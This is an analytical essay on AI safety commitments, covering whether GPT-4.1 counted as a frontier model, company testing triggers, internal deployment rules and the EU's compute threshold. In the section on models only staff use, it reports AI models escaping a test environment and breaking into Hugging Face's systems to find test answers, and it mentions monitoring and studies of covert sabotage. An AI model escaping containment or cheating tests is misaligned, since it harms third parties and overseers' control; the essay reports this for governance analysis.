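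GPT-4.1 was strongest at programming and long documents. It solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, against 49.3% for o3-mini, 41.0% for o1 and 38.0% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they wouldn't run on its systems. Counting those as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%, which was still the highest on the launch page but not in the industry. Google and Anthropic had already reported scores above 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using their own set-ups. Under the moving reading, the July clause therefore doesn't cover GPT-4.1.

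OpenAI signed the July text, so the September 2023 clause never bound it, but testing GPT-4.1 against that clause is still informative. GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4, presumably the best model OpenAI had produced by September 2023. If the reference point moves to GPT-4.1's release in April 2025, the model clearly fails, because it would also have to beat o3, which OpenAI released two days later and so must already have finished.

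The Seoul definition is the hardest to apply. If its reference point is fixed, GPT-4.1 has to match the best models of May 2024 to be in scope. In OpenAI's public table, it beats both that month's version of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the same five of seven tests, losing only on the two saturated ones. GPT-4.1 is therefore in scope under this reading.

If the reference point moves, whether the commitments cover GPT-4.1 depends on what it means to match "the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On overall ability, GPT-4.1 probably falls short, because o1 was better at most things. GPT-4.1 also lost to GPT-4.5 on 16 of 24 tests, but six of those losses were by less than one percentage point. If those count as matches, GPT-4.1 matched or beat GPT-4.5 on 14 of the 24. OpenAI justified withdrawing GPT-4.5 by citing GPT-4.1's "improved or similar performance on many key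 capabilities", which is close to the Seoul wording.

Another approach is to compare models on individual capabilities. If matching the best models on any one capability is enough, GPT-4.1 qualifies, because OpenAI reported a record score of 72.0% for it on questions about long videos. This reading would probably cover too many models, including some small ones that are good at one task. Requiring a match on every capability would exclude too many. Even o1 would not count as a frontier model, because it scored 22.1% on a test of finding the right passage in a long conversation, while GPT-4.1 scored 57.2%.

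| Wording | What GPT-4.1 had to do | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, fixed | beat the best models of July 2023 | yes |
| July 2023, moving | beat every model released by April 14, 2025 | no |
| September 2023, fixed | beat OpenAI's best model of September 2023 | yes |
| September 2023, moving | beat the best model OpenAI had produced by April 2025 | no |
| Seoul, fixed | match the best models of May 2024 | yes |
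| Seoul, moving, on overall ability | match the best models of April 2025 | probably not |
| Seoul, moving, on any one capability | match the best models of April 2025 at something | yes |

OpenAI could also have argued that GPT-4.1 fell outside the Seoul definition, which covers only general-purpose models, though there is no sign that it did. When GPT-4.1 arrived in ChatGPT, the company called it "a specialized model that excels at coding tasks & instruction following", in a post that Willison (2025) copied to his blog. But a model can be better at some tasks than others and still be general-purpose. The launch page advertised GPT-4.1 for tax questions, legal documents and financial data as well as programming, and *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as general-purpose.

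Even if a pledge covers GPT-4.1, it may not require a system card. The Seoul text requires signatories to report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and OpenAI could say that its launch page did most of this. Under the more demanding July 2023 pledge, reports should include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The strongest case that OpenAI broke a promise therefore rests on reading the July pledge with a fixed reference point. Its drafters probably intended that reading, as argued above, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute it.

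### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI's later reports covered many models that a narrow definition of "frontier" would exclude. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published less than four months after GPT-4.1's release, deals mainly with two large models, but a short appendix gives standard safety results for three smaller ones. These include gpt-5-thinking-nano, which the card lists as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. The appendix covers harmful requests, jailbreaks and image inputs. The main text also has some results for small models. On prompts from biology experts trying to extract dangerous information, gpt-5-thinking-mini responded safely 93.6% of the time and the full-sized model 92.1%.

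These small models matter because they presumably produced much of what free ChatGPT users saw. ChatGPT switched to the mini versions of GPT-5 when people reached their usage limits.

OpenAI also published reports on specialised models. In October 2025, it released *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, which covers two models that classify content. By late 2026, the list on its *Deployment safety* page included cards for two models that are not general-purpose in the Seoul sense, an image generator and a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images.

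The clearest contrast with GPT-4.1 is OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), which covers two voice models, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. OpenAI wrote new tests for the ways people use voice, including whether users become emotionally reliant on the model. GPT-Live-1 scored slightly worse on emotional reliance than the older voice model (0.82 against 0.88), but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI skipped its tests of whether the models could help improve AI, because both were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

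Heidecke's reasoning about GPT-4.1 seems much more convincing here. OpenAI had reason to skip one set of tests for dangerous abilities because the model in this case was weaker than another, but it still published the results that depend on how people use the product and how well its safeguards hold up.

A day later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covered a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as having "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology, the level at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. Luna, the cheapest, would fail any test that required it to beat the best models available, but OpenAI still thought it needed protection against misuse in both fields.

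So OpenAI came to report on more models than most readings of its promises require. This weakens the argument that reporting on models behind the frontier is too burdensome, at least for a large company, since models in one family share much of their training and many of their safeguards. But OpenAI has no obligation to continue, and it can return to its April 2025 position without breaking any promise that outsiders could clearly identify.

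*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI also released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card, having published one only for the less powerful GPT-5.4 Thinking. The post describes GPT-5.4 Pro as probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. The problem went back at least as far as o3-pro, according to a later note in the post.

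OpenAI says a Pro version is the same underlying model with more computing power for each answer. For GPT-5, it therefore treated the standard version's safety results as good evidence about Pro and did not repeat the tests. This is reasonable for testing, say, whether the model refuses to write hate speech. It's less convincing for dangerous abilities, because the extra computing power is meant to make the model more capable. The Seoul commitments also apply to "models or systems", so a Pro version could count as a frontier system in its own right even if it shares its weights with a model that already has a card. OpenAI moved some way towards this view with GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* still uses the standard model's results for most purposes, but OpenAI tested the Pro version separately where it judged that the Pro setting could materially affect the risks.

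## Company safety frameworks and what triggers a new test

When OpenAI chose which tests to repeat for GPT-5.5 Pro, it was judging whether earlier results still applied to the changed model. Companies set rules for this judgment in their safety frameworks, which the Seoul signatories promised to publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks. A capability threshold offers protection only if the company tests its models against it, so the rule for when to test largely determines which models a framework covers in practice.

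Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities at least once per fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The policy defined effective compute roughly as the training compute a model would have needed if nobody had improved the training methods.

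### What counts as a fourfold increase

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to an earlier model. If the last model a company tested used 10^25 operations, and a new model uses 2 × 10^25 with algorithms that need half as many operations to reach the same result, the new model has 2 × 2 = 4 times the effective compute. That increase is large enough to require a new test, but doubling compute or efficiency alone would not have been.

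Each new model is compared with the last model tested, so small increases add up. A model with three times the effective compute of the tested one doesn't trigger a new test. If its successor triples effective compute again, that successor does trigger one, because it has nine times the effective compute of the tested model.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted the same measure with different multiples. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required tests at every twofold increase. DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in its first framework, from May 2024, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* now lists as defunct. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective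 compute doubles in about 3.8 months, quadruples in 7.6 and grows sixfold in 9.8, so a twofold multiple on its own requires about twice as many tests as a fourfold one. Anthropic's three-month limit would come before any of these increases, so in practice its 2023 policy could require the most frequent tests.

Companies can count training compute, but they have to estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing a new model's performance with what they would expect from older methods. This difference matters most for distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the last tested model has an effective compute of 10^25. The company then builds a large model at 10^26, doesn't test it yet, and uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on its answers. Even if algorithms are now twice as efficient, multiplying training compute by efficiency gives the small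 model an effective compute of 10^25, the same as the tested model, so it needs no test. But the small model might perform as well as an ordinary model with an effective compute of 5 × 10^25. Judged by performance, it would then be at five times the tested level and need a test.

Once the company has tested the large model, neither method requires a test of the small one. This is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because the small model is unlikely to be much better at anything than the model it imitates. However, testing the large model reveals little about the small one's safeguards. OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 had the same problem.

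### Why the companies dropped their multiples

By late 2026, the four companies had mostly replaced these multiples with judgements about ability, although Anthropic also relies on the calendar.

| Company | Trigger in the first version | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | July 2026: a report every three to six months on all public models, plus an extra analysis when a new one is "significantly more capable" |
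| OpenAI | December 2023: a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: a plausible chance that a new or updated deployment reaches a capability threshold. November 2026: also a review before each new stage of use |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | September 2025: the first external release of a new frontier model, then later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |
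| Meta | February 2025: unexpected performance for a model of its class, or signs of an ability that a threat scenario requires | April 2026: frontier abilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes" in three areas |

Anthropic gave the most detailed reasons. In October 2024, it kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In a review of the policy's first year, published at the same time, Anthropic admitted that the latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

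In the same review, Anthropic found a more serious problem with the multiple. The 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer, so a model should pass its tests only if it would still be safe with six times the effective compute. With a new test due at four times, that would leave a margin of 1.5. But the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. Anthropic did not know roughly how much ability a fourfold increase would add, and a fourfold trigger is safe only if the company knows this.

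Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the last version before a complete rewrite, still set the trigger at a fourfold increase. But it defined that increase by results on automated tests in risky domains, so the trigger was already, in effect, a measure of ability. In early February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5, which made one of its own models the fixed reference point.

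Anthropic (2026) presented the February 24 rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The most controversial change concerned its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic now argued that pausing while others continued could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

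In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he credited it for admitting the change in advance. In a follow-up post on the new text, he called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He still listed the regular risk reports among the parts that matter most.

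In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the multiple of training compute that had triggered new tests. Its *Preparedness Framework* now has two capability thresholds for each area of risk. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the changes mainly as a way to focus on the most severe risks and on safeguards that work in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds a reason more directly related to the trigger, which is that developers increasingly update models without retraining them from scratch. A multiple of training compute would miss many of these updates, so OpenAI wanted automated tests that it could run often. The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety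 reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who later defended the decision on GPT-4.1, replied that automation had helped strike "a good balance".

OpenAI kept size as a trigger only where the law requires it. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal compute thresholds but makes clear that the separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

Google DeepMind said its September 2025 revision was meant to match its rules to the severity of each risk. It sharpened the definitions of its "critical capability levels", the company's term for capability thresholds, and described its risk assessments in more detail (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, welcomed the new levels but found the new section on governance thin. It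 objected mainly that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Meta gave the most general explanation, arguing in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that safety work has to scale with the technology. It described the new framework as more rigorous. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems. Meta's first framework did not include loss of control as a risk area, so a model that is good at evading oversight can now require closer attention even if it would not help a hacker or a weapon maker.

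### Models already in service and cheaper versions

Anthropic has the broadest rule for models already in service. Its Risk Reports must cover every model publicly available on a given date, whatever its age, size, price or capabilities. For each model, the company must describe its safeguards and provide evidence about its abilities and behaviour, though it can analyse similar models together.

Older models can still get little attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter of more than sixty pages on misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions, but only about one page of it covers models other than the two most capable, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". This is defensible for misalignment, since weaker models are less able to carry out sabotage unnoticed. It would be harder to defend for misuse, where a weaker model with poor safeguards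 can be easier to exploit.

A new model may also go months without being covered by a Risk Report. The cutoff date for a report can be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after that. A model released just after the cutoff could therefore go uncovered for about seven months, unless Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than those already analysed. The system cards that Anthropic publishes with new releases partly fill this gap.

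OpenAI's framework has no similar schedule for retesting every model in service. A model needs a new assessment if a significant change in how OpenAI offers it, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, means the old one no longer applies. The framework also covers incremental updates and distilled models, but only when they show unexpectedly large increases in capability. OpenAI has to do some testing to discover such an increase, and inexpensive automated tests on every version would be enough.

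Google DeepMind's September 2025 rule covers later versions of a model until the company retires it or deploys a more capable one. Suppose Google releases a strong model in January and a stronger one in June, then gives the January model new tools in July. The rule no longer requires a new assessment of the January model, even if millions of people still use it and the tools make it much better at finding security flaws. Google could still choose to reassess it, but the framework shares this weakness with the moving reading of the Seoul definition.

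A trigger based on training compute would miss an upgrade like Meta's Muse Spark Contemplating, which is built on an existing model, Muse Spark, and coordinates several AI agents while it works on an answer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers new tests in all three risk areas of Meta's framework and concludes that the upgrade stays at the same risk levels as the original. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-5.4 Pro.

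### Models that only staff use

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that showed how dangerous a model can be before its public release, which is when the White House red-teaming promise takes effect. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with a stronger unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, to look for the answers to the test. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, compared internal failures of this kind to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

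Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have each had some rule for internal models. Anthropic's reports cover an internal model if the company determines that its risks of misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, the reports cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. Under Meta's first framework, the company would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but a core research team could keep using it.

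Anthropic's rule has already made a difference. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to release it. Under a rule tied to release, the public might never have heard of the model. Rules like Anthropic's will probably matter more in future. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in late November. If it keeps training them, its own staff may be among the few people using the strongest ones.

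OpenAI changed its approach after the Hugging Face incident. In August, it had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company needed to go beyond its existing framework. It also introduced a monitoring rule for training and tests involving tools, covering models "of Sol capability or higher". Because Sol is a fixed reference point, the rule will cover more models as cheaper ones catch up with it. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

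OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments with no live internet access. In the internal stage, employees use it for practical work, and in the external stage it becomes available to others. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

Moving a model from research to staff use deserves its own review because it greatly expands what the model can reach. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and OpenAI's own infrastructure. A test showing that a model can't escape a sealed environment provides little reassurance about what it would do with this access.

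A change in how OpenAI uses a model triggers a review. A frontier model moving into staff use needs one even if it is no larger or more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI is also willing to hold a model back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a review at each transition helps less with models that have already passed the final transition. A model that has been on the market for a year has no further stage to enter, so a new assessment still depends on OpenAI noticing a relevant change.

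### Ability, size and the company's own judgement

Triggers based on ability can cover systems that triggers based on size miss, including distilled models, upgrades like Contemplating, and models with new tools. They can also distinguish between models that a company releases together. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

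Which models an ability trigger covers depends mostly on what the company compares them with. For example, a company's flagship might score 100 on a measure of hacking ability where the danger level is 75, and an update might raise its cheap model from 60 to 80. A rule that requires a new test only when a model is significantly more capable than any the company has analysed would not cover the cheap model, and neither would a rule based on a multiple of effective compute. A rule that requires a test whenever a model could plausibly reach the danger level would cover it. OpenAI's rule is of this second type, although it exempts deployments whose risks an existing safeguards report already addresses. That exemption is sensible if the cheap model has the same protections as the flagship, but risky if the company assumes this without checking.

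Using ability instead of size to trigger tests does not by itself bring many more deployed systems into scope. Anthropic's framework has the widest reach of the four because it covers every public model on a set date, so no one has to judge whether a model is big or capable enough. Its ability trigger alone would mostly cover new flagship models.

Ability triggers give the company much more discretion. Anthropic could admit in 2024 that its tests were three days late because the policy contained a number. A trigger such as "significantly more capable" sets no date against which to measure a delay. For internal models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis, but the 30 days start only if it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks.

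Effective compute also left room for discretion, since the company estimated its own algorithmic efficiency and outsiders rarely knew even the raw compute. The old triggers were therefore less objective than they looked, and Anthropic's experience with the buffer suggests they were also less precise. I still expect a company under commercial pressure to find it easier to decide that an improvement isn't "significant" than to report 3.9 when it calculated 4.1.

 

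The checks on this discretion are mostly internal. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each Risk Report. About once a year, an outside firm reviews only whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures. The firm could confirm that a report came out on time, but it would not reassess whether a particular model was significantly more capable than the last. Anthropic's policy recommends a stronger check for the industry as a whole, in which third parties would decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate.

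ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal models and systems in November 2026. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. These are useful checks on models that OpenAI already considers important, but none of the four organisations is specifically tasked with finding models that OpenAI should have tested and didn't.

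## The European code and its line in training compute

Under the company frameworks, each developer mostly judges for itself whether a model needs a new test. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves less to the developer's judgment. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers the models that the EU's AI Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

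### A voluntary code attached to a law

Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

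A lower line helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above this line can still fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

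| Training compute | Usual status under the Act | Chapters of the Code that apply |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10^23 | not a general-purpose model | none |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | general-purpose model | transparency, copyright |
| above 10^25 | general-purpose model with systemic risk | all three |

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Eight of the sixteen original signatories in Seoul signed the full Code. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI are not on the list. The headline of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports Meta's refusal.

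Many of the 21 are small firms that have probably never trained a model with 10^25 operations, so they have no obligations under the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider with no systemic-risk model may still sign the chapter if it specifies which of its models it is signing for. Two of the signatories, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, make image generators. The Seoul definition probably excludes these tools, but the Commission may count them as general-purpose because they can produce a wide range of pictures.

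A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. The European Commission warns that such a company may get more requests for information and for access to its models. For a signatory, the Commission focuses on whether the company follows the Code, and may reduce a fine in recognition of what it has done. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them since August 2, 2026. Leaving the Code changes how a company proves its compliance, but it doesn't take any model out of the Act's scope. A company that withdraws from the White House or Seoul pledges, by contrast, has no remaining obligations under them.

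The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to delay its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, has been in force since July 27. It did not change the classification of general-purpose models or the 10^25 presumption, but it removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and so give it general validity across the EU.

The amendment also confirms that following a code creates no "presumption of conformity", meaning that a regulator need not assume a signatory is complying. Only official technical standards create that presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date. The Code remains the main practical guide until such standards exist.

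### A fixed number and a moving definition

The training compute threshold is only a shortcut for the Act's own definition, under which a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Seoul commitments use nearly the same wording. The European Commission expects this level to change over time, while the Seoul text comes with no official view on the question.

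The Act therefore combines a definition that moves with the leading models and a fixed compute threshold, and the two match less well over time. In 2023, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was almost certainly among the best in the world. By late 2026, a model could be well above that threshold and still be far behind the leaders, so it would be in scope under the threshold even though it might not meet the definition.

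The Act deals with this by letting the provider object. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is an exception and lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the company, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. The company can't base its argument on safeguards, because the Commission regards a model with good safeguards as a well-managed risky model. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially.

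The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if the model has an equivalent impact. The Commission's published answers on the Act list the criteria, which include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. This power could cover a small model that millions of people use, but it requires a separate decision for each model, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

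In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". Under the Act, OpenAI would have to prove that claim to the Commission if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI has not published how much compute the training used.

The Commission compares a model with its rivals as of the date of notification, and a model does not automatically leave the rules' scope when a better one later overtakes it. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously while the model is in use. The Act is much clearer than the Seoul text on this point too.

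### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters after each prediction takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

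For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator arrived at the same figure.

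| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | no |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the parameter count in the formula is 37 billion.

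A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. About 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips running at their rated speed would take a year to perform 10^25 operations.

Neither method is exact, and the European Commission accepts any estimate the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model whose true figure is slightly above the threshold. This matters little while the compute used to train frontier models grows fourfold a year, since few models will be that close to the threshold.

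As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to include in a model's training compute all the computation that contributes to its capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which it distilled the new one.

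### Models that were already on the market

The obligations for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Providers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment kept this deadline, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Llama 3.1 405B qualifies for the delay, and GPT-4.1 does too if OpenAI offered it in the EU at its launch.

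The July 2023 White House clause exempted existing models permanently, while the Act only postpones their obligations by two years, to August 2027. That is a long time for an AI model, and a company that retires its older models before then may never have to bring them into compliance. An open-weight model, however, stays in circulation even if its developer withdraws it.

The delay may also cover some newer products. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it applies the 2027 deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Suppose a company finished a pre-training run in early 2025, released the model in June and put out a much better version in 2026 after further training. On a literal reading, the 2026 version still counts as the June 2025 model, so the company has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.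 The Commission probably wouldn't accept this for a large jump in ability, but the guidelines don't rule it out.

When older models have to comply, the Commission will not require providers to retrain them or make them unlearn data where this is impossible or disproportionately difficult. Providers must disclose and justify any resulting gaps in compliance.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who wrote the best-known defence of compute thresholds, also argue that compute tracks cost. Training runs above the line are expensive, so the rule spares developers with little money. Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to manipulate, because with a given training method, a developer who uses fewer operations to stay under the line usually gets a less capable and less dangerous model.

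They propose only limited uses for the threshold. It should give regulators a view of the riskiest models and make companies put enough resources into understanding them. It can also trigger precautionary safeguards, if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. They also think the EU mostly uses its threshold in this limited way, since crossing it leads to notification, testing and risk assessment, not a ban.

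They don't offer a formula for where the line should be. Nobody knows how much risk comes with a given amount of compute, so a low line will cover harmless models and a high one will miss dangerous ones. Which mistake is worse depends on what developers must do once they cross the line. If they only had to send the regulator a letter, setting the line too low would do little harm. The EU requires much more, which strengthens the case for a higher line or an easy way to object.

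It is also unclear whether the line should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to raise it: experience may show that models just above the line pose little risk, and cheaper computing will bring smaller companies over the line, where they will find the requirements harder to bear. Other factors could justify moving it in either direction, such as how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope. For example, an ability to find flaws in old software matters less once most organisations have fixed them.

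Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the main case against such thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that people who set thresholds overestimate their ability to predict what a model of a given size will be able to do. She concluded that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail.

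In one comparison, Hooker notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, performed better than Falcon 180B, a much larger open-weight model from 2023. By the formula above, training the Llama model took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of Falcon's total. If regulators use a threshold anyway, Hooker recommends adjusting it as the distribution of new models changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

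Heim and Koessler accept that she raises relevant problems but think she misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They see it as a first filter, which doesn't need to rank models precisely because tests do that afterwards. They also expect the link between compute and ability to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the line covers harmless models, because testing can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the line, because they may never be tested. DeepSeek-V3 also makes the weakening look less gradual. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and reported in January 2025 that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and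 programming. By the formula, one of the strongest models in the world at the time was probably below the EU's line. The Commission could still designate such a model, but someone would have to notice it first.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a similar objection, citing "sparse" training methods that reach a given performance with fewer operations. It adds that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute. The EU's notification rule helps the Commission with this problem, but the public still depends on outside estimates.

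### More ability from less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that make a model more capable without a matching rise in the compute that a threshold measures. They support thresholds and want to fix these gaps. The Commission's guidelines, published after the paper, addressed some of them.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Commission's counting rule |
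|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | about 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | counts if the provider does it |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | up to 10 times less training compute | leaves out the original model's training |
| Expanding a small model into a larger one | 20–76% less training compute | includes the small model's training |
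| More computation per answer | about 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | does not count |

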